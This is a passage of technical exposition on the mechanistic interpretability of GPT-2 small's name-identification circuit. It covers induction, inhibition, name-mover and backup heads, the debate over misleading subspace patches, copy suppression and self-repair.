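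Two of the four, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", as induction heads would. To check whether these patterns were specific to sentences about names, the researchers fed the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads with the most attention to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the most attention to the token after that copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token. This is evidence on our third question, whether a mechanism works beyond the inputs that revealed it, but the test covered only each head's own behavior, not its link to the inhibition heads.

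Patching the inhibition heads' keys showed that three heads with more diffuse attention (5.8, 5.9 and 0.10) helped the model through those keys. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 hurt it through the keys, although they helped through the values. An ordinary ablation of either head would have combined the two effects and made the link through the values look weaker than it is.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the induction and duplicate-token heads contribute. They had already separated two signals in the inhibition heads' output, one for S1's position and a weaker one for its name. When they replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement outputs came from sentences that repeated a different name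 at the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large.

This is good evidence on our second question, whether the content of an earlier state matters. The experimenters swapped one realistic output for another, and the effect depended on whether the two outputs differed in position or in name. The heads at S2 mainly supply the position of the repeated name, and the inhibition heads pass that position on to END.

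This link is V-composition, so a duplicate-token head and an inhibition head with fixed attention patterns could merge into one virtual head that moves information from the first "John" directly to the token "to". The next link, from the inhibition heads to the name-movers' queries, does not allow such a merge.

### The previous-token heads and the keys at "went"

If 5.5 and 6.9 are working as induction heads, something must have added information about the previous token at the position of "went". Wang and colleagues therefore path-patched earlier heads into the induction heads' keys at S1+1. Patching heads 2.2 and 4.11 lowered the logit difference most. On the random sequences, these two heads also attended to the previous token more, on average, than any other heads in the model.

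This experiment comes closer than most of those in the previous section to testing K-composition separately. It changes only what one previous-token head contributes to the keys at one position, leaving the queries and values unchanged. The change must pass through the induction heads and later layers to affect the answer, so even a modest drop supports the whole sequence. The replacement output came from an ABC sentence, in which the token before "went" was another name. A stricter test of whether the label's content matters would have been to insert a label that should send the induction heads to a different position.

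Wang and colleagues also looked for the position-pointer version of induction, in which an earlier head feeds the induction heads' queries, but patching those queries at the second "John" had no significant effect. The induction heads therefore appear to use labels rather than copied positions on this task, although their own output then serves as a position signal.

This link is less clear in the weights. *Talking Heads* reports components that stand out for the links from 3.0 to the inhibition heads and from the inhibition heads to 9.9, but none for the link from 4.11 to 5.5. Yet 4.11 has the highest overall K-composition scores in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. The two findings are compatible if the link uses many dimensions. A previous-token head must pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which one or two directions could hardly encode, whereas one direction is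 enough to distinguish the first name from the second.

### Removing whole groups

Path patching tests one route at a time, while removing a whole group of heads roughly measures how much the circuit depends on that group. Wang and colleagues first replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on ABC sentences, which left a logit difference of about 3.10. They then did the same to groups of heads inside the circuit.

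| Group removed from the circuit | Logit difference left |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 |
| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9, with 5.8 and 5.9) | 0.97 |
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0, with 0.10) | 0.60 |
| Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 0.24 |
| Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | 2.11 |

Removing the previous-token heads does almost as much damage as removing the induction heads, as we would expect if the induction heads depend on them. Previous-token head 4.11 matters more than head 2.2. Removing only 4.11 leaves 1.75, while removing only 2.2 leaves 2.28.

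The induction and duplicate-token heads supply similar information, but removing either group makes a noticeable difference, so neither can simply replace the other. The name-mover heads seem dispensable only because backup heads take over when they are missing.

These figures measure each group's total effect across all routes, not the strength of any single link. They also come from a model in which all heads outside the circuit were disabled. In the intact model, some of those heads might compensate for part of the loss.

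### Induction heads that do not supply the next token

At the second "John", an induction head would usually raise the logit of "went", the word that followed the first "John". That prediction is wrong there, because the next word is "gave", and "went" is also wrong at "to".

The induction heads contribute because the inhibition heads use the same output differently, reading it four tokens later as a signal that "John" is repeated and as a pointer to S1. In the random-token tests, 5.5 and 6.9 do behave as ordinary induction heads on repeated sequences. A head's function therefore depends partly on which later heads read its output, and the behavioral definition of an induction head does not capture this.

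Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output of an induction head comes to act as a pointer. They expected most of the position signal to be about the relative positions of S1 and S2, but had little evidence for this. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Researchers can then look at the texts that activate each feature.

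Kissane and colleagues applied this method to the attention output of layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5. They set one feature at a time to zero and found three whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens that had earlier appeared just before or after "and". The circuit might therefore depend on which side of the "and" in "Mary and John" S1 was on, rather than on its distance from S2.

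They tested this without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered sentences. They scored the results on a scale where 0% is the result with those outputs set to zero and 100% is the result in the intact model.

- In one test, they changed both names, added text at the start and added more text between S1 and S2. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference.
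- In the other, they changed only "and" to "alongside". The model kept just 43%.

The 93% result is evidence against a signal based on distance, because the added text changed the distance between S1 and S2. The 43% result is evidence against a signal that only distinguishes the first name from the second, because changing "and" to "alongside" does not change their order. But 43% is well above zero, so these layers must also supply a useful signal that does not depend on "and".

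Ordinary copying might produce part of this signal. From the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John". That token is "went" in "When Mary and John went" but "and" in "When John and Mary went", so copying it would distinguish the two orders. This explanation is tentative because both tests replaced the output of whole attention layers, so they cannot show which heads supply the signal.

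Kissane and colleagues also found a likely reason why the model uses head 5.5 for this task rather than 5.1, the other induction head in the same layer. Head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. When they changed the earlier of two matching tokens in ordinary text, 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. In our sentence, the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so only one token matches.

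### Checks that remained undone

Wang and colleagues list several tests that they omitted for lack of time:

- For the duplicate-token heads, they did not check whether the QK matrix, applied to token embeddings, gives high scores to identical tokens.
- They did not check whether these heads' OV matrices copy information from position embeddings, as a head that reports a position might be expected to do.
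- For the induction heads, they did not repeat the analysis by which Elhage and colleagues had confirmed copying and K-composition from the weights.

They also did not explain why the inhibition heads attend to S2, though they found that this attention carries information out of that position.

Later work on the weights fills some of these gaps. *Talking Heads* identifies two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 that stand out, and these separated repeated tokens from unrepeated ones well on random tokens. This supports the head's role in detecting repetition, but it does not settle whether the head also copies the position of the first "John". *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco, 2024) used a similar decomposition to trace signals between heads on this task and found redundant paths that earlier studies had not described in such detail.

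## What the inhibition heads tell the name-mover heads

Without the inhibition heads' usual signal, the name-movers attend less to "Mary" and more to "John". Wang and colleagues also tested whether the content of that signal determines which name the name-movers attend to less.

### Reversing the two signals

The inhibition heads could identify the repeated name with a token signal, which encodes the name itself and would keep the name-mover heads from attending to "John" wherever it appeared. They could also use a position signal, which encodes where the name first appeared and would keep the name-movers from attending to that place, whatever name was there. Both signals pick out the same word in an ordinary sentence, so Wang and colleagues separated them by running the model on the original sentence while replacing the outputs of all four inhibition heads with their outputs from another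 sentence.

The table applies their substitutions to our example. The logit difference is still the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and the measured values are averages over their dataset.

| Source of the inhibition heads' outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went …, John gave" | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
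| "When Alice and Tom went …, Tom gave" | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| "When John and Mary went …, Mary gave" | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| "When John and Mary went …, John gave" | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| "When Tom and Alice went …, Tom gave" | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| "When Mary and John went …, Mary gave" | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the bottom row, John is still the giver in the input sentence, but the model makes "John" about 24 times as probable as "Mary". The name-mover heads now attend to the first "John" and copy it.

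This is the most direct evidence so far on our second question, whether the content of an earlier state determines what a later one does. In every row, the inhibition heads are active and their outputs come from a real sentence with a repeated name. If their signal only switched the name-movers on, the six results would be similar.

Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching in this experiment because the name-movers and other late heads affect one another, and path patching would have frozen those interactions. The logit differences therefore include effects through every route from the inhibition heads to the answer. But they also measured the name-movers' attention, and found that the two signals together account for all of its average preference for the indirect object over S1.

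### What near-additivity means

The fitted values come from a formula with two terms:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. Wang and colleagues report an average error of 7% of the baseline logit difference.

The formula fits because each signal has nearly the same effect regardless of the other. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the token signal. Inverting the token signal lowers it by 1.78 with the original position signal and by 2.17 with the inverted one. When the signals conflict, their effects partly offset each other, and the position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

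Two numbers approximately describe all six results, which could have been any six values if each combination of signals had its own response. But the results are averages, which could hide interactions between the signals in particular sentences. The signals could also have additive effects without occupying separate directions of the residual stream.

All six measured values are higher than the fitted ones, by 0.28 on average. Adding that constant to the formula would reduce the average error to about 3%. The constant might reflect a slight bias toward the indirect object that comes from elsewhere in the model and doesn't depend on the inhibition heads.

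### Where the position signal comes from

As the previous section described, the induction and duplicate-token heads at the second "John" supply most of the position signal but little of the token signal, so most of the token signal must reach the inhibition heads another way. It most likely comes from the residual stream at the second "John", which the inhibition heads attend to and which contains the name's embedding.

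Wang and colleagues also patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal doesn't depend on S1's absolute position. They suggested that it encodes S1's position relative to S2. The result fits equally well with a signal for whether S1 was the first or second name, because a longer opening changes neither the distance between S1 and S2 nor the order of the names. Tests by Kissane and colleagues are evidence against a signal based on distance.

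### One-dimensional channels

A head's output can vary in 64 dimensions, and the six substitutions replaced all of them. *Talking Heads* looks for the part that carries the position signal among the 64 components into which it splits each head's OV matrix. The method, singular value decomposition, writes the matrix as a sum:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\, a_k b_k^T$$

Component $k$ reads along $b_k$ with strength $s_k$ and writes along $a_k$, so everything it writes lies on one line. Component 1 of head 8.10 is called 8.10.1.

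Deleting the component with the highest composition score with name-mover 9.9 usually weakened that head's preference for the indirect object, as the previous section described. *Talking Heads* measures this preference with an inhibition score, which is 9.9's attention to the IO minus its attention to S1. The score averages about 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the component with the highest composition score in each inhibition head left it at about 0.3. Keeping only the strongest component, the one with the largest $s_k$, reduced it to 0.04, so strength alone does not identify the important component.

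The experimenters then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along the output direction of 8.10.1, scaled by a number they chose. They used 200 sentences, half with the IO first and half with the subject first. Lowering the number made 9.9 attend less to the first name, and raising it made 9.9 attend less to the second. The same vector therefore helped the model on half of the sentences and hurt it on the other half. Its direction came from the weights, so it contained no information about the names in the sentence or which of them was repeated. Vectors from random heads and other components did not have this effect.

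The experimenters also intervened one link earlier in the circuit. They added a vector from the two-dimensional output space of duplicate-token head 3.0 to the residual stream at one of the first two names, just before the inhibition heads. This too changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

A single line is not enough when there are more than two candidates. *Talking Heads* gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, which the model had to supply. Scaling one component moved head 9.9's attention mostly to the first or last object. Scaling three components at once produced a separate region of settings for each object. Using settings from the correct object's region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The regions became small and fragmented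 at around nine or ten objects. *Talking Heads* used the correct answer to choose the region, so these gains show what the later heads can do with a good position signal but don't show that the model can compute one.

### Attention scores made of a few terms

The channels in *Talking Heads* come from the weights and are the same for every text. Franco and co-author Mark Crovella instead asked which directions a head uses on a particular input. They decomposed the reading head's QK matrix, which splits its attention score into 64 terms:

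$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

The term for $k$ is large if the stream at the destination has a large component along $u_k$ and the stream at the source has a large component along $v_k$. Franco and Crovella treated the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise and discarded it. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often just two or three. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six terms when it attended strongly to a token, while name-mover 9.9 used a larger but still recognisable set.

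Some of this sparsity comes from the rule itself. If a score had the terms 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, the rule would keep only the 5, because the other four add up to zero. A small count is therefore weak evidence that a head responds to only a few features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives better evidence. In a toy model, attention scores decomposed into a few terms only when the input contained a pair of features relevant to the head. For the name-task heads of Pythia, another family of language models, the decomposition generally became sparser during training.

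Franco and Crovella used the remaining terms to trace a name-mover's score back to the earlier heads that wrote along the relevant directions. Many heads seemed to contribute to 9.9's score when they used the whole residual stream at "to", but inhibition heads 8.6, 7.3 and 7.9 stood out when they used only the selected directions. When restricted to its most frequent links, the full trace included 69% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and 52% of the heads in the restricted trace belonged to that circuit.

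They also tested the links by intervention, subtracting from the stream only what one earlier head had written along one later head's selected directions. This lowered the logit difference for almost all the links they tested, and adding the same vector a second time generally raised it. When they changed only the input to the later head, the altered stream usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original (1 means the vectors point the same way). These small changes are closer to Woodward's ideal than replacing a head's entire output, because they leave nearly everything else the same.

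### How patching a direction can mislead

Overwriting one direction instead of a whole output makes an intervention more precise, but it can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a tiny network that copies its input. From an input $x$, it computes three hidden numbers and then an output:

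$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The first number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, an experimenter replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\, v$$

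where $h'$ comes from the other input. Suppose the network runs on 1, so that $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and the experimenter patches from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is 5. It looks as if this direction stores the input, but $h_3$ still contains 1. The patch has used the variation in the disconnected number to change the dormant one. If the experimenter replaces both $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from the other run, the result is $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1.

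A transformer's MLPs have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP converts the activations of 3,072 neurons into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the activations' dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the inhibition heads and the name-movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. The search method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. The patches exchanged activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. Makelov and colleagues measured the fractional decrease in logit difference:

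$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before it}}$$

At 100% the model has no preference between the names, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one on average.

| Patched activation | Decrease in logit difference | Patches after which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
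| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at "to" | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output by itself. Patching the whole MLP instead slightly helps the model choose the right name. The test sentences used different names and templates from the search, so the direction was not just fitted to particular sentences. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, although random weights contain no learned representation of a name's position.

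The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most changes the name-movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The inhibition heads also write along it. Makelov and colleagues therefore did not reject patching directions, but they argued that a changed answer is not enough evidence unless the experimenter also knows how the model writes and reads the direction.

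### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several developers of the search method, argues that the so-called illusions are ordinary facts about distributed representations, and that the test for them can reject a good explanation. In the tiny network, the direction $h_3$ carries the signal, but even it has a part that doesn't affect the output. Without that part, it becomes $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this shorter vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ looks illusory by this test.

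That result depends on the shorter vector's length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling the vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the apparent illusion larger. In this example, rescaling does the opposite, since the output becomes 5 and $h_3$ passes the test. But the misleading direction passes too, because the tiny network's output depends on only one direction and both vectors become that direction once the disconnected part is removed. The test therefore can't separate them in this network, whether or not the vector is rescaled.

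For GPT-2, the comparison with the whole MLP is better evidence because it doesn't rely on that decomposition. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real representations of position whose effects normally cancel, so that patching one exposes its effect. They consider this implausible because their argument predicts misleading directions in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and all of those MLPs would need such cancelling pairs.

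Wu and colleagues also thought that switching only 4.2% of the answers meant that the search had failed to find any structure in the MLP. A large fractional decrease in the logit difference can leave the answer unchanged. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest on the wrong name, halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three that each shifted the logit difference by half could together reverse the answer.

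The two groups agree about where the position signal is. In their own search, Wu and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that produced the intended answer about 70% of the time, compared with about 48% for a direction in layer 8's attention output and 4% for the MLP.

Even a well-supported direction can exaggerate a signal's normal effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). It also notes that a patch can activate a dormant pathway without making an unusually large change, so checking the patch's size would not reveal the problem.

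### Which results the objection affects

The objection has little force against the six substitutions, the trace back to the induction and duplicate-token heads, or the test with longer openings, because Wang and colleagues inserted complete head outputs from real sentences in all of them. They therefore never moved one part of an output without another part that normally cancels it.

The scaling experiments in *Talking Heads* are more open to the objection that the intervention activated a dormant pathway, because the experimenters chose the size of the inserted vector, which could be larger than anything the head normally writes. But they chose the vector's direction based on its composition score instead of searching for one that changed the answer. Deleting the same components also weakened inhibition, which a dormant pathway would not explain, because deletion removes something the head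 normally contributes.

*Talking Heads* also answers the objection with a patch between matched sentences. Replacing only the activations in the inhibition channels reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and switched the answer in 35% of cases. The paper compares this with the −8% that Makelov and colleagues reported, but that figure is for an MLP, not the inhibition heads. A more relevant comparison is with the six substitutions, where inverting the position signal in the heads' complete outputs took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, a decrease of about 128%. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sentences, but the channels had somewhat less effect than the complete outputs, as we would expect if the channels carry most of the position signal. By contrast, the misleading MLP direction had a much larger effect than the complete MLP.

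The small interventions by Franco and Crovella are less open to this objection because they changed only directions that affect the later head's attention score. A direction disconnected from that head could not have changed its score.

In the scaling experiments, scaling a component of 8.10 was enough to redirect 9.9's attention, but Wu and colleagues found no direction in any single layer 8 head that switched the model's answer when they patched in its ordinary values. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, but patching them together still produced the intended answer less than 20% of the time. The two experiments measured different things, and attention can shift without changing the answer. An artificially strong vector from one head may also have an effect that several heads normally produce together.

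## Backup heads, negative heads and what removing a head shows

The three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" into the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other late heads changed their outputs and made up for most of the loss.

### The eight backup heads

With the name-movers removed, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits. They set aside the heads that already had a role in the circuit, kept the eight others whose effect was above 2%, and called them backup name-mover heads. In the intact model these heads behave in quite different ways:

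| Backup heads | Behavior before the name-movers are removed |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend and copy much as name-movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to the IO and S1, and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1, and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to S2 |

Only half of the backup heads look like spare name-movers. A head that copies both names equally adds nothing to the logit difference, so it can help only if removing the name-movers changes its behavior. Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 inconsistently, once as copying the name at S2 and once as writing against it.

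Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the name-movers on their own prompts, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. The backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the name-movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups compensates for part of the loss.

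Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of name-mover 9.9 grew as the model was trained further on the name task. It suggests that dropout is part of the reason but does not test this.

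### How head 10.7 suppresses a copy

The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logits of the names they attend to. When the sign of their output is reversed, they pass the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. When Wang and colleagues removed the name-movers, the negative heads also helped compensate. Both had a weaker effect against the right answer, and 10.7 had a slight effect in its favor.

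McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain what 10.7 does on ordinary text. Take the words "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, here "love". Their output adds a vector to the residual stream at "and" that raises the logit of "love".
2. The query of 10.7 picks up this prediction and matches it with the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
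3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues tested the second step using the model's weights. For the query they used the vector that raises a token's logit, and for the keys they used the first MLP's output for each token. The matching token received the highest score for 95.72% of the vocabulary. Matching tokens stood out much less when the query was also an MLP output, so the head responds to predictions rather than simply matching similar tokens. For the third step, they found that for 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most.

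They then removed everything else that 10.7 does. The restricted head could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could write only against the tokens it read. They compared its effect with that of removing the head's direct contribution to the logits altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $D$ measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. The result was 76.9% on average over ordinary web text, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head had the largest effect. So copy suppression accounts for most of the head's direct effect, although McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when or how strongly it acts.

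It is also unclear why negative heads form. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads let the model hedge and so avoid large losses when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, but they note that this effect may be incidental.

### How suppression turns into repair

On the name task, the name-movers predict "Mary" and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction, so removing the name-movers leaves 10.7 with less to suppress. Suppose one head adds $x$ to a logit and a later head subtracts $0.7x$ in response. The first head's direct effect is $x$, but removing it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, because the later head's subtraction disappears too.

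McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name-movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. They also found from the weights that when a name-mover copies a name, the backup heads attend less to that name and the negative heads attend more. Without the name-movers, the backup heads therefore copy "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less, and both changes raise the logit difference.

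It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction that raises the logit for "Mary" from the change passed to the later heads' queries, most backup heads wrote much the same output as before, so they must respond to something else in the name-movers' output. Even the negative heads depend only partly on that direction.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

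Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same kind of compensation outside the name task. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

where both changes concern the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that token's logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

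Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, in several families of models. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the change, which is called self-repair. This repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some tokens it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

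They identified two sources. One is the normalisation step just before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. A head that strongly supports the right token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the removal,

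$$\Delta\,\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\;\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the factor therefore repairs more than half of the 0.5 loss. In Pythia-160M, only this normalisation comes after the heads in the last layer, yet Rushing and Nanda still measured repair there.

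On the tokens where a head mattered most, normalisation made up for around 30% of the direct effect lost by removing it, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. They also describe it more loosely as a share of the self-repair.

The other source of repair is a small set of neurons in later MLPs that partly cancel what an earlier head wrote, and cancel less when that head is removed. In one test on Llama-7B, the most active of these "erasure" neurons repaired at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Which neurons matter most depends on the text. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the tokens.

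According to McDougall and colleagues, the Pythia models were trained without dropout but still show self-repair and a weaker form of copy suppression. This is evidence against dropout as a general explanation, though dropout could still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers correct whatever errors remain in the answer represented so far in the residual stream. On this account, if one head copies the name, later heads don't, and if it doesn't, one of them does. In support of this, the backup heads started copying names when the experimenters gave them the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. Later heads may be unable to redo the work of these heads.

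### A response in proportion

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later "backup" heads are responding all along, and that removing the name-movers only reveals this. The word "backup" suggests instead that these heads switch on when the name-movers fail. A single removal can't distinguish the two accounts, so the researchers changed the signal by varying amounts.

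They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names had changed places, and set the outputs of name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 to values between those for the two sentences. At $\lambda = 1$ the outputs are normal, at $\lambda = 0$ they favor neither name, and at $\lambda = -1$ they are the outputs from the other sentence. A head that switches on should stay level until the signal gets weak enough. A head that responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

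$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is the head's contribution to the right answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the name-movers, and $\gamma$ is the slope. Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13.

This agrees with other evidence. Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the name-movers increased the backups' response, and the backups as a group already contributed 0.57 in the intact model. But the new results don't fit the older list of backup heads very well, because heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the four that most resemble name-movers, showed no measurable response.

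Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to only three settings and then checked it at two settings in between, which shows that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. The list of heads that qualify also depends on choices made in the analysis. If the setting at $\lambda = 1$ is left out, two of the later heads no longer qualify, and a head that the intervention can't reach now qualifies. With a different reference convention, all ten later heads qualify.

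Normalisation also plays a smaller role in their account. In four larger models that judged whether statements were true, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This need not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure, since replacing one realistic activation with another may not reduce the norm of the residual stream. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed on the name task, the backup heads' effect still grew about 80% as much.

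### Preemption

Philosophers of causation call cases like this preemption. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots and kills someone while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee hesitates. The trainee's shot caused the death, even though the victim would have died without it. If we checked only whether the outcome changes when we take away the shot, we would wrongly conclude that the trainee didn't cause the death.

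Ablating the name-movers is a test of that sort, so the 5% drop doesn't show that they were doing almost nothing. Woodward's definition avoids this mistake by holding everything else fixed. If the supervisor doesn't shoot in either case, taking away the trainee's shot saves the victim. Gong and colleagues likewise held the backup heads at their normal outputs. Path patching also holds other components fixed, and it showed that the name-movers had large direct effects.

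Backup heads raise a related problem, because removing one makes no difference while the name-movers are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model. Their method instead ranks heads by how much the effect of removing each one grows once the name-movers are gone. It placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. The comparison favors their method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight known backups for what they did after the name-movers were removed. The freezing experiment is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on that list being right.

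The comparison with preemption fits head 10.7 less well, because that head is already active before the name-mover heads are removed and opposes the right answer less afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component would be if other components fully compensated for its removal. The answer depends on whether "effect" refers to what the model uses or what it depends on, since it can use a component without depending on it. An explanation of how the model reaches "Mary" should describe the components it uses. Self-repair casts less doubt on large ablation effects than on small ones. When removing the inhibition heads nearly eliminates the logit difference, later heads have evidently not made up for the loss.

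### Late heads as states that respond to other states

The heads that complicate ablation are further examples of one internal state acting on another. Head 10.7 responds to a prediction that earlier components have written into the residual stream, and that prediction need not match the word at the current position.

In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the name-movers remain active when their outputs favor the other name, and the contribution of head 10.7 shifts accordingly, so the content of the prediction matters as well as its presence. The effect appears to pass through the later heads' queries, as the copy-suppression account requires. Across the ten later heads, the slopes correlated with how strongly the weights link the name-movers to each head's queries (0.82), but not with the links to keys or values.

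McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression well beyond the name task, in tests over the whole vocabulary and on ordinary text. On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 opposed the token that an induction head would predict, and did so more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. It therefore works against the output of both circuits, apparently by the same mechanism.

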